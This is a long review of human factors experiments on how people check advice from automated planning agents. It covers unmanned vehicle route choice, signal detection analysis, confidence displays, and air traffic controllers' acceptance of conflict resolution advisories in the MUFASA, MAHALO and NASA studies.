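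The stronger tendency to accept plans follows from the same change. If hits rise and misuse stays the same, the formulas make c fall by half as much as d′ rises. In the 2024 experiment, d′ rose by 0.39 and c fell by 0.17, close to that ratio. People could have accepted more plans without becoming more credulous, by applying the same standard as before to correct plans that now looked better.

If the same gain in d′ had come from catching more bad plans, c would have moved the other way. Misuse would have had to fall from the low-transparency figure of 28% to about 17%, and c would have risen almost to zero. So when a study reports both d′ and c, the direction in which c moved is a clue to where the improvement came from.

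The extra leaning towards accepting the agent's advice was not unreasonable either. For someone with a d′ of 2.18 and an agent that is right 75% of the time, the best c is about −0.50 if both kinds of error are equally serious. Participants averaged −0.40, so they were still a little too suspicious to maximise accuracy. In a defence setting where accepting a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one, a c of −0.40 could be far too lax.

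Decision times fit the same account. The researchers timed only correct decisions, and in nearly four in five of those made with high transparency in the 2024 experiment, people were accepting a right plan. Faster average times therefore mostly show that people approved good advice more quickly, and are weak evidence of how long they spent on bad advice.

### Do people look closely enough?

The researchers suggest that people catch no more bad advice because they do not examine the extra information closely enough. This idea comes from theories that people attend to information according to what they expect to gain from it. If an agent is usually right, people usually gain nothing by checking its advice carefully, so they learn not to.

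The strongest support comes from *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Some of the students also saw the bar charts in both sets of missions and judged on each mission whether the charts were accurate. They were worse at this when the agent had also recommended a vehicle. The charts were of the same kind in both cases, so seeing a recommendation appears to have made them inspect the information less carefully.

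But the charts significantly improved people's choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with them. If closer inspection were enough to produce better choices, the charts should have helped at least as much without a recommendation. People may notice that a number is wrong and still struggle to work out which vehicle is better after correcting it.

Figures from the 2024 experiment also suggest that recommendations lead people away from answers they could have found alone. Before working with the agent, participants in the group shown in the table completed 20 practice missions unaided and chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. When the agent later recommended the wrong vehicle, they chose the right one only 72% or 73% of the time, despite having had more practice. The comparison is rough, because the missions on which the agent erred may have been harder than the practice ones.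 Still, participants might have caught more of the agent's bad plans by ignoring its recommendations.

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) observed checking more directly in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants could verify the agent's advice with a calculator, but using it reduced their earnings. More transparency led them to use the calculator less and did not make their decisions more accurate. The fuller display may have made them complacent. It is equally possible that they saw no reason to pay to redo the display's sums, even though those sums were what needed checking.

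These results do not show where people looked, and Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 data cannot distinguish people who ignored the agent's reasoning from people who read it without understanding it. On every mission, participants also had to judge the accuracy of the information, which must have prompted some inspection. Telling people to check was evidently not a full remedy, because those with high transparency still accepted 35% of the more reliable agent's wrong plans.

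Practice did not clearly help people catch mistakes either. In the larger of the 2025 vehicle experiments, people who began with high transparency did no better over their first 50 missions than those who began with low transparency. Over the last 50, high transparency was associated with more hits, higher sensitivity and faster decisions, but Tatasciore and colleagues found no significant corresponding change in correct rejections. Participants seem to have learned to use the charts to confirm good advice sooner than to find bad advice. The comparison involved only about 30 people on each display, and their skills were still improving when the experiment ended.

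The experiments do not rule out another explanation. When the agent makes a mistake, the high-transparency display gives small clues to it, through a missing symbol or a wrong number. But it also puts a prominent green border around the wrong bar and may label the wrong vehicle "better". Some people may catch a mistake because of the clues while others miss one because of the border or label, leaving the average unchanged.

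If people are not looking, designers need to give them a reason to look. If the display is misleading because it is too persuasive, designers should make the agent's inputs easier to compare with the map and its conclusions less conspicuous. An experiment could test this by keeping the factor symbols but removing the borders and labels, and using an eye tracker to record whether people compared the charts with the map before accepting the agent's advice.

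## Choosing an unmanned vehicle: stakes, time pressure and other ways to prompt checking

A fuller display will not help people catch more bad plans if they have little reason to study it. Researchers using the vehicle-choice task have therefore tried to give people a reason by raising the stakes, letting them decide when to see the agent's reasoning, reminding them to check, showing how confident the agent was, and withholding its recommendation altogether. They have also tested whether the fuller display still helps people who are hurried or busy with other work.

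### Raising the stakes

Loft and colleagues also varied the stakes in the experiment where participants had to pay to check advice with a calculator. A wrong choice reduced the participant's bonus, and the reduction was larger on high-risk missions. On those missions, participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations, but they also reported a higher workload.

Few other changes to the vehicle task have led people to catch more bad plans. People may correctly reject more plans simply because they have become more suspicious, but these participants also paid for more checks, so they probably found some actual mistakes.

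The result makes sense if people weigh the cost of a check against what it might save. Suppose someone believes the agent is wrong one time in five. A wrong choice costs 10 cents on a low-risk mission and 50 cents on a high-risk one. A check costs 5 cents and catches every mistake. Checking then saves an average of 2 cents on a low-risk mission and 10 cents on a high-risk one, so it is worth its 5-cent cost only when the risk is high.

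The same calculation shows how a fuller display could discourage checking. If the charts convince this person that the agent is wrong only one time in twenty, a check on a high-risk mission saves only 2.5 cents on average and is no longer worthwhile. Skipping the check is then sensible given that belief, though the belief may be false.

That may be why people used the calculator less when the display was more transparent. They also took longer over high-risk decisions than low-risk ones, but only when the display was less transparent. Loft and colleagues count the saved time and effort as benefits. That is reasonable if speed matters most, but a designer who wants people to slow down for high-risk decisions might disagree.

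A later experiment did not reproduce the effect of stakes. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues used the same payment scheme with 73 students and labelled each mission "low" or "high" risk. The label made no significant difference to hits, correct rejections, sensitivity or bias. The researchers doubt that the stakes seemed too low to participants, because the same scheme had worked before. Each person saw only 30 wrong recommendations, divided between the two levels of risk, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

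The calculator may explain the difference. In the earlier study, people who cared more about a mission could get a reliable check from the calculator. In the later one, they could only study the same display more closely, and had at most 24 seconds to decide. Higher stakes may help only if people have an effective way to check. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could vary the stakes with and without a calculator.

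### Letting people ask for the reasoning

Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to check better if they could choose between the low- and high-transparency displays on each mission, because someone who asks to see the agent's reasoning probably intends to read it.

In the experiment with 73 students, participants had six seconds to look at the weights and environmental factors for a mission. They then rated the mission's difficulty and chose a display before seeing the agent's recommendation. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the simpler display appeared by default, and participants could click for the fuller one at any point before deciding.

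They asked for it on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although it appeared at once and carried no penalty. In the first experiment, 12 of the 73 students never asked for it and four asked every time. In the second, 21 of the 88 never asked and 12 asked every time.

Letting people choose the display did not significantly improve their sensitivity or increase correct rejections compared with showing either display automatically. In the smaller experiment, people accepted 91% of correct plans when they could choose, almost as many as when they always saw the fuller display, and their bias (−0.42) fell between the values for the two displays. They also reported a higher workload when they had to choose, but people in the larger experiment did not.

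In the smaller experiment, people tended to request the fuller display on missions they found harder. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. That seems a sensible way to ration effort, and it may be why they gained nearly as many hits as people who always saw the fuller display.

But the agent is not necessarily wrong on the missions that operators find hard. In the smaller experiment, participants asked before they had seen the advice, so nothing suspicious in it could have prompted them. In the larger one, suspicious advice could have prompted them to ask, but they still caught no more wrong plans. To use the option well as a safeguard, people would need some sense of when the agent had made a mistake, which they were already struggling to detect.

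Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to conclude that people asked too rarely. They could not simply compare missions with and without a request, because people asked more often on harder missions. They also point to another study of unmanned vehicles, in which participants asked for more information on 68% of trials. Those participants were faster to decide and about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information.

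The option to request the fuller display was also unlikely to help much, because always showing that display did not raise correct rejections across the laboratory's pooled experiments. Showing it on request could help only if people read it more carefully after asking for it, and there was no sign in these experiments that they did.

### Reminding people to check

A simpler approach is to tell people to be careful. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever their trust in the agent seemed inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make their decisions more accurate or increase the benefit of a more transparent display.

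This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to fix poor checking with warnings or training slides. One likely reason is that a general reminder doesn't show where the mistake is. In the vehicle task, a person who heeds the message still has to compare several symbols and numbers on the map with those in the charts, and on most missions will find nothing that changes the answer. A more specific prompt, such as "compare the rain on the map with the rain in the chart", might work better, but the designer would need to know in advance which mistakes the agent is likely to make.

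### Too little time

Most of the vehicle experiments give people enough time to solve a mission themselves. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) compared a 25-second limit with a 12-second one. With the shorter limit, people used the agent's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

In the 2024 confidence experiment, which had a 25-second limit, students took an average of about 14 seconds to reach a correct answer in unaided practice, and between 10 and 12 seconds with the agent's help. These times suggest that a 12-second limit would stop many people before they had worked out their own answer, so they would have to judge the recommendation on a partial check.

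Tatasciore and Loft found that higher transparency, meaning a clearer display of the agent's reasoning, improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. Hurried people with the fuller display were still less accurate than unhurried people with the same display.

The benefit that remained in the time-pressure experiment, higher sensitivity, again came more from hits than from correct rejections, according to a later account by Tatasciore and colleagues. They also describe a stronger leaning towards accepting advice. An organisation that shortens the time for approval should therefore expect worse checking, which a better display may not make up for.

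### Too little attention

Operators in the field often have other work to do while they check plans. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) gave participants extra tasks without automated help alongside the vehicle missions. According to the team's later summaries, transparency again raised sensitivity, mainly by increasing hits, but did not offset the harm from the extra work. It also had no effect on decision time, workload, trust or usability.

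The fuller display did not affect workload or decision time here, although reductions in both are among the main benefits of transparency elsewhere. When vehicle selection was the only task, the fuller display often made decisions faster and easier. If those benefits disappear when people are busy, single-task experiments will make the display look more useful than it would be in a control room. But one experiment is not enough to show that they generally disappear.

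People also differ in attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared displays with no, medium and high transparency. More transparency led to more accurate use of advice among people with higher attention control, but did not benefit people with lower attention control.

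Average performance can therefore improve even when one group of people gains nothing. The study's suggested applications include choosing operators for their attention control, training them and redesigning displays. Simplifying the display seems the safest of these, because even an operator who does well on an attention test may do badly when tired or interrupted.

### Showing how confident the agent is

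If people cannot examine every plan closely, the agent could indicate which ones most need checking. In the 2024 experiment with 131 students, Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 of them a confidence rating with every recommendation. The other 64 did the same missions with the same 75% reliable agent but saw no ratings.

Each of the agent's recommendations was rated "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and participants learned in training that these meant a 60% and a 90% chance of being right. The ratings were accurate. In every 100 missions, 30 of the 50 recommendations with the lower rating were right, as were 45 of the 50 with the higher rating.

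Overall, the ratings made no difference. People who saw them accepted 89% of right plans and rejected 72% of wrong ones, compared with 88% and 73% for people who did not. Sensitivity was 1.98 with ratings and 1.99 without.

Participants did take some account of the ratings, however. The table compares their decisions at the two levels of confidence. The best c is calculated from the sensitivity in each column and the share of right plans, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

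| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Hits | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Best c | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| Time per correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

When the agent was rated only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong, did not differ significantly between the two confidence ratings. The ratings therefore changed how readily people rejected advice but did not help them find mistakes, and the shifts under the two ratings roughly cancelled out over the whole experiment.

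For the "somewhat confident" plans, the students' cut-off was almost exactly the one that would make them right most often. For the "highly confident" plans, they were far too suspicious by that standard. They chose correctly on about 88% of those missions, while accepting every plan unchecked would have been correct on 90%. However, five highly confident plans were wrong in each 100 missions, and the students accepted only about two of them, while someone who didn't check would have accepted all five.

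The ratings also had little room to raise accuracy in this experiment. An ideal operator with a d′ of about 2 would be right on roughly 87% of missions without the ratings and 89% with them. Even a plan with the lower rating was more likely right than wrong, so the rating alone was never a reason to switch to the other vehicle. The null result is therefore weak evidence about ratings that separate good advice from bad more sharply.

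Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low confidence rating would prompt people to check the charts, so that those with the fuller display would accept more right plans and reject more wrong ones. This did not happen. The hit rate was four points lower for plans rated somewhat confident than for those rated highly confident with both displays, falling from 93% to 89% with the fuller display and from 89% to 85% with the simpler one.

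People took longer over correct decisions when the agent was less confident. They may have inspected its plans more closely, or the average may have risen because more of these decisions were rejections, if rejecting a plan takes longer than accepting one. Rejections made up more than a third of correct decisions when the agent was less confident, compared with about 7% when it was highly confident.

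Real confidence ratings are also likely to be less trustworthy than these, which the experimenters assigned to match the agent's actual record. An agent that has missed the rain on a route also leaves it out when estimating its chance of being right, so it may report high confidence in the plans that an operator most needs to question. Tatasciore and colleagues warn of this danger, and the lower rate of correct rejections for high-confidence plans suggests that it is serious.

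### When low confidence means probably wrong

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found a clear benefit from confidence information. They studied in-flight icing, a build-up of ice on an aircraft that can make it stall (lose lift). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

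Pilots who saw the system's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

The confidence ratings in the icing study were much more informative than those in the vehicle task. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, almost the same as for the vehicle agent, but low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Rejecting all low-confidence advice would therefore usually have been correct in the icing study, whereas rejecting every "somewhat confident" plan in the vehicle task would have been correct in only two cases out of five.

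Some of the pilots said they always rejected low-confidence advice. This policy requires no skill at spotting mistakes. It worked because the system was usually wrong when its confidence was low, though it also meant rejecting the one low-confidence recommendation in four that was right. If engineers improved the system so that its low-confidence advice was usually right, pilots who kept rejecting it would make more mistakes than they avoided.

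The difference in ratings probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, but perhaps not all of it. The pilots were experts, and they could see the effects of a decision and revise it. Some of the benefit may have come from recognising a mistake after acting on it, which an experiment with a single accept-or-reject decision cannot measure.

Workload from other tasks may also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in some experiments people responded better to alarms with three levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", than to alarms with two. Those participants also had another task, so they may have relied more on a quick cue about where to look. In other experiments, where participants judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, more detail about the strength of the aid's evidence did not help.

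A designer could estimate in advance whether confidence ratings are likely to help. If even low-confidence plans are usually right, ratings will mostly make people hesitate over correct plans. If low-confidence plans are usually wrong, ratings can prevent many mistakes, though it may then be better for the agent not to propose those plans.

### Withholding the recommendation

The most drastic way to make people think for themselves is to give them the agent's information without its recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiment, in which students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The table compares the two sets. Its second row covers only the two thirds of students who saw the charts.

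| | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen | 89% | 85% |
| Displayed information judged correctly | 93% | 94% |
| Time per correct decision | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |

The agent's recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions, and people working with them did better than either the agent or people alone. Human-machine teams do not always beat their better member. With recommendations, people also decided faster and rated the system as more usable.

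The evidence that recommendations reduced scrutiny is much weaker. A difference of one percentage point is less than one extra correct judgement in 60 missions. If recommendations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about one experiment in 25. The presence of a recommendation accounted for about 5% of the variation in each person's judgements of the information, compared with 16% of the variation in their choice of vehicle.

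The measure is also indirect. People judged the information in a three-second window after choosing a vehicle, and they were nearly always correct with or without a recommendation, so a more sensitive test might reveal a larger difference in scrutiny. When they had no recommendation, participants reported a higher workload with charts than without, which fits the idea that they were studying the charts harder.

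Researchers disagree about whether systems should make recommendations. Critics argue that a ready answer weakens people's control over the decision and encourages them to defer to the system. They prefer systems that organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the operator. Supporters reply that people usually make better decisions with recommendations, even if they don't use them perfectly.

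Supporters can cite this experiment's four-point gain in accuracy, and critics can cite the better judgement of information when there was no recommendation. The charts did not significantly improve choices made without a recommendation, but this is only weak evidence against the critics, because the charts' effects with and without recommendations did not differ significantly.

Recommendations can raise accuracy and still weaken the human check. In a hypothetical calculation, an operator who is right about which vehicle to choose 85% of the time when working alone starts receiving recommendations from an agent that is right 82.5% of the time. The agent is no more likely to be wrong on missions that the operator finds hard. If the operator combines each recommendation with their own impression in the way that produces the most correct choices, they will be right about 90% of the time, close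 to the 89% that the students achieved. The table shows where the remaining mistakes fall.

| Wrong choices per 100 missions | Operator alone | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent is right | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| When the agent is wrong | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Total | 15.0 | 9.9 |

Recommendations cut the total number of mistakes by about a third, but the operator makes more than twice as many on the missions where the agent is wrong. Even a careful operator who wants to be right as often as possible should usually follow the agent in doubtful cases, because it is right more often than their own impression. Following it will lead them into some mistakes that they would have avoided alone.

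In this example, recommendations prevent about nine mistakes and cause about four, so whether they help overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If following a wrong recommendation did more than about twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, this operator would do better without recommendations, or with a much stricter standard for accepting them. That could happen if the agent's errors came from failing to detect threats, such as an enemy position on the route.

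Other researchers have given pilots choosing a diversion airport help that did not include a recommendation. The vehicle experiments did not test an intermediate option, in which the operator studies the charts and makes a provisional choice before seeing the agent's recommendation, then looks again only if the two differ. The operator would still judge every mission independently, and the agent could still catch human mistakes. But this would take longer, and operators who knew a recommendation was coming might put little effort into their own choice.

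## Air traffic control: why controllers reject workable advisories

Unlike most people in the vehicle experiments, air traffic controllers usually have their own solution in mind. They routinely keep aircraft apart without advice from a machine, and they develop their own ways of doing it. They can therefore compare a planning agent's advisory (a proposed manoeuvre to keep aircraft apart) with what they would have done themselves.

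Developers of these tools have worried mostly about disuse, the rejection of good proposals. Westin (2017) reports in *Strategic Conformance* that several attempts to introduce software that detects and solves conflicts have failed because controllers were reluctant to accept it. One suspected reason is that the software solves problems in an unfamiliar way. For example, it might always pick the shortest route, while a controller prefers to send the two aircraft in clearly diverging directions.

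### One conflict, at least ten solutions

A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come too close to each other. In en-route airspace, where airliners cruise, aircraft must normally stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

Suppose one aircraft is flying east and another north at the same altitude, both at 480 knots and 80 miles from the point where their tracks cross. They will meet there in ten minutes. If the controller turns the eastbound aircraft about 5 degrees to the right now, it will pass behind the other with 5 miles between them. Turning it 5 degrees to the left will take it in front at the same distance. Turning the northbound aircraft instead gives two more solutions. The controller could also make either aircraft climb or descend by 1,000 feet, or slow either one by about 40 knots, although airliners at high altitude have little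 room to change speed. That makes ten solutions, not counting any that combine manoeuvres or move both aircraft.

Controllers also choose when to act and how much room to leave. Turning an aircraft by 8 degrees instead of 5 increases the separation from 5 miles to nearly 8. A controller who waits until the aircraft are five minutes from the crossing needs a turn of about 10 degrees to get 5 miles.

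All of these solutions keep the aircraft apart, so a controller who rejects one and uses another has rejected a plan that is correct by that standard. The controller may still have a good reason, such as a third aircraft nearby or a manoeuvre that takes less work to arrange. Most experiments on advisories have counted acceptances and rejections without establishing whether the rejections were sensible.

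### MUFASA: advice from oneself

Researchers on the European project MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) wanted to know whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers imitated one with recordings of the controllers' own work. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gives an early account of the experiment, and Westin's later thesis describes it in detail.

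Sixteen professionals from the control centre at Shannon in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route traffic, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training and one worked in a control tower. The group averaged only two and a half years' experience.

In the first week, the controllers directed simulated traffic by hand in two-minute scenarios, each containing one planned conflict along with other aircraft. The researchers made four versions of each of four basic scenarios by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points, so that controllers would solve the same conflict several times without noticing. All the aircraft stayed at one altitude, so controllers could change only heading and speed. When a controller selected an aircraft, a coloured ring around it showed which headings were safe.

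The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. In the final week, the same controllers worked the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. It drew a proposed heading or speed on the display, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half the advisories were conformal, meaning they matched how that controller had solved the conflict. The other half were based on a colleague's solution, which moved the other aircraft or used a different type or direction of manoeuvre. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred.

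| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standard deviations from average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The difference in acceptance was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and controllers also agreed more with matching advisories and responded to them faster. Rejecting an advisory took about two seconds longer than accepting one, which supports the suspicion that faster average decisions in the vehicle experiments partly reflected a larger share of acceptances. But matching sped up both acceptances and rejections, so a larger share of acceptances can't explain the whole difference in response time here.

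Controllers accepted 75% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic, a difference almost as large as the effect of matching. They also seemed to mind a colleague's solution less when busy. The gap in agreement between their own solutions and a colleague's was 0.33 standard deviations in heavy traffic and 0.61 in light traffic, although this contrast could be due to chance. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advisories. If so, they accepted advisories most often when they checked them least, and a designer who treated acceptance as a sign of success would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the busy scenarios.

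Controllers rejected 175 of 512 advisories, including 64 of the 256 that replayed their own solutions. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised these as replays. If all 512 had been replays, controllers would still have rejected 128 at the same rate. Most of the rejections therefore need some explanation other than a clash with a colleague's style.

### Why would anyone reject their own solution?

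Controllers might reject a workable advisory because they solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, because they distrust anything that comes from a machine, or because they can't see from the display why the advisory makes sense. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these three possible reasons in 2015 with 14 Swedish participants, nine of them trainees.

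To measure consistency, the researchers had each participant solve one conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. The two aircraft were on tracks that crossed at a right angle, a layout the researchers chose because it has no obvious best solution. How consistent participants looked depended on how the researchers classified their solutions. Only three of the 14 always turned the same aircraft to the right. But seven always made the aircraft they moved first pass behind the other, and four always made it pass in front. All five experienced controllers were consistent in this broader sense, although they disagreed about whether passing behind or in front was better.

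This suggests how a replay could fail to match what the controller has in mind. Suppose a controller always sends one aircraft behind the other but has no fixed habit about which one to move. In the first week, the controller turns aircraft A behind B. Three weeks later, the controller is thinking of turning B behind A when the advisory proposes an accurate copy of the earlier action.

Participants did not describe their habits reliably. Seven of them had always solved the conflict by having aircraft A pass behind B. In a questionnaire about how they would prefer to solve it, none of them chose that arrangement, and four said they would send B behind A. A developer who modelled an individual controller from interviews could therefore produce advisories that the controller says they want but would not use.

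Inconsistency is a plausible cause of the MUFASA rejections, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers measured it in different people. According to Westin and colleagues, some of the MUFASA advisories were also averages of the controller's repeated solutions rather than exact replays, and these may have matched less well. The choice of responses could also have produced rejections. A controller who liked the proposed turn but wanted 5 degrees more had no button for that, so it was reasonable to reject the advisory and enter a new heading.

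The test for bias against machines was too small to be conclusive. Five experienced controllers received advisories in two sessions. The researchers told them that the advisories came from a controller in one session and from automation in the other, although the solutions were the same. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so acceptance could barely differ between the sessions. However, they rated the solutions attributed to a controller as slightly safer and more like their own, and those attributed to automation as riskier.

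Two participants also agreed with a statement that they had accepted advisories despite disagreeing with them, so an acceptance rate of 95% can include decisions that the controller thought were wrong or second best. Those controllers may have thought a workable solution was not worth disputing. In real traffic, this attitude would save effort on safe advisories but could be dangerous if an advisory was unsafe.

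The nine trainees tested the display using two versions of the safety ring, one showing safe headings at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing safe combinations of heading and speed. They accepted 78% of advisories that matched their own style (14 of 18) and 67% of those that did not (12 of 18). This difference of two advisories was not statistically significant, as Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) also report in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*. A result this imprecise is compatible with both the MUFASA effect and no effect.

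The version of the display made no difference to how many advisories the trainees accepted, although they found the fuller version easier to understand. Both versions showed which manoeuvres were possible, which is useful for checking that an advisory is safe, but neither showed why the advised manoeuvre should be better than the trainee's own idea.

### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

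A later European project, MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), used models instead of replays. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports that 34 controllers took part in Italy and Sweden and that 32 provided usable data. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as 36 in its text and 35 in its abstract. The figure of 36 may include everyone who took part in the first stage, because the researchers collected 1,296 solutions at 36 per person. These controllers were far more experienced than those in MUFASA, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

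Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six conflicts repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that handled routine work and proposed a change of heading for one aircraft in a conflict. The proposal came from one of three sources:

- a personal model that imitated the individual controller
- a group model that imitated the participating controllers as a whole
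- an optimised model that ignored their habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from the route as possible

The personal models were simpler than the project's aims suggest. Six solutions to each conflict were too few to train a neural network on one person, so the researchers built the personal advisories themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers' own solutions varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left, so some of the personal advisories may have matched the controller poorly. The group model was a trained neural network, and the optimised model learned by trial and error in simulation.

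The researchers also varied how much the display explained. The simplest version showed only a line for the proposed heading. Another added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The fullest also gave a short text explanation, including the distance at which the advisory aimed to keep the aircraft apart. Every controller received all nine combinations of source and explanation for two conflicts. They could accept an advisory as it stood, make a small change to the heading, or make a larger change. The Swedish controllers could also reject it and move the other aircraft.

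If personal advice were simply better, it should have come out ahead everywhere. The table shows what happened instead.

| Conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Controllers' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, tracks at 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Highest for optimised advice |
| Italy, tracks at 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, tracks at 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised advice both above group advice |
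| Sweden, tracks at 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Personal and group advice both above optimised advice |

The results for the first Italian conflict fit the idea of matching especially poorly. Controllers changed the separation by an average of 0.5 miles in the optimised advisories, compared with 1.6 miles in the advisories meant to imitate the controllers. They also rated the optimised advisories as closer to what they would have done.

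Part of the explanation is that the researchers gave the model different options in each simulation, so "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. In Italy the model proposed early, small turns with a fairly tight margin, while in Sweden it proposed later turns with a margin of more than 10 miles, about twice the legal minimum. The results therefore do not show that Italian controllers like efficient advice more than Swedish controllers do.

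### How much room a controller likes to leave

The researchers divided the controllers in each country into two groups, according to whether their usual separation distance was closer to or further from that of the optimised advisory. The closer group generally accepted the optimised advice more readily and changed it less. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer group left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles.

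This finding deserves some caution because the comparison allowed 84 possible tests, covering seven measures, three levels of explanation and four combinations of country and conflict. Eleven gave significant results, and about four would be expected by chance. One of the eleven contradicted the finding, with the more distant group agreeing more with the optimised advice. Still, most of the significant differences were in the same direction, and a controller who likes 6 miles would plausibly want to alter an advisory that aims for 10.

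A fuller explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and in some cases seemed to lower it. Westin and colleagues suggest that stating the target distance helped controllers see that it differed from their own. They argue that an explanation should help people decide whether an advisory suits the situation, even if they then accept fewer advisories.

That is the right aim for a safeguard, but MAHALO does not show that the explanations achieved it. Controllers who saw the distance an advisory aimed for could tell whether they liked it, but nobody tested whether they could tell a safe advisory from an unsafe one. A controller who prefers 10 miles and changes a sound advisory that aims for 7 has understood the explanation but has not made the traffic any safer by the legal standard.

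Cocchioni and colleagues recommend personalising separation distance. This would need much less data than imitating a controller's whole style, since the controller could choose a preferred margin. They also state that controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice, but the four results are mixed and support only a weaker claim.

### When the controller asks for advice and then rejects it

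MUFASA and MAHALO used short scenarios with one planned conflict each. In August 2012, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a fuller simulation in which five controllers managed neighbouring sectors of busy airspace around Cleveland, one each, in 40-minute sessions. Homola, Morey and colleagues analysed six of these sessions, with traffic about 50% heavier than normal, in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*.

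The NASA controllers could ask a tool called the auto resolver to solve any conflict it had detected, and they did so for 22% of the conflicts they saw. They carried out 118 (46%) of the 258 usable solutions the tool displayed and rejected the other 140. This acceptance rate is lower than the 57% for a colleague's solutions in MUFASA, even though the NASA controllers had requested the advice.

Controllers seem to have rejected solutions partly because of the work needed to carry them out. They could send a new route electronically to the half of the aircraft that had a data link. For the others, they had to read out the instruction by radio and then enter the change. Controllers rejected 47% of solutions that moved an aircraft with a data link and 74% of those that moved one without. They also rejected 75% of solutions for aircraft that another controller was responsible for, which required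 coordination, compared with 51% for their own aircraft. These are simple comparisons among five people, and the factors may overlap, but it is plausible that controllers would reject a safe solution if it took more work than the alternative.

Some rejections were related to the type of manoeuvre. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, compared how controllers and software solved conflicts across the whole NASA simulation. Under conditions close to today's, controllers solved 83% of their conflicts by changing altitude alone and 10% by changing route or heading. When the software worked alone in the most automated condition, it seldom changed an aircraft's altitude. Most of the auto resolver's suggestions were also changes of route, and controllers often rejected one and then gave the same aircraft a new altitude.

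However, these preferences were not fixed. When controllers could send new routes by data link, the share of conflicts they solved by changing a route rose to 32%. Some of that increase may have come from accepting the auto resolver's suggestions, which became available at the same time. But long route instructions are laborious to read out by radio, so controllers may have favoured altitude changes partly because they were quick to say. A personal model trained on controllers who used only radio would still favour altitude changes after data link had made new routes easier to send.

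Controllers liked the tool despite rejecting some of its solutions. On average, they rated their confidence in its solutions at 5.5 out of 7. Two of the five ranked it as their favourite tool and the other three ranked it second. They used it at a steady rate through all six sessions. After rejecting a solution, they most often tried the other aircraft in the pair. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers sometimes requested a solution as a way of "testing the waters", to see how a possible route would fit the surrounding traffic before deciding what to do.

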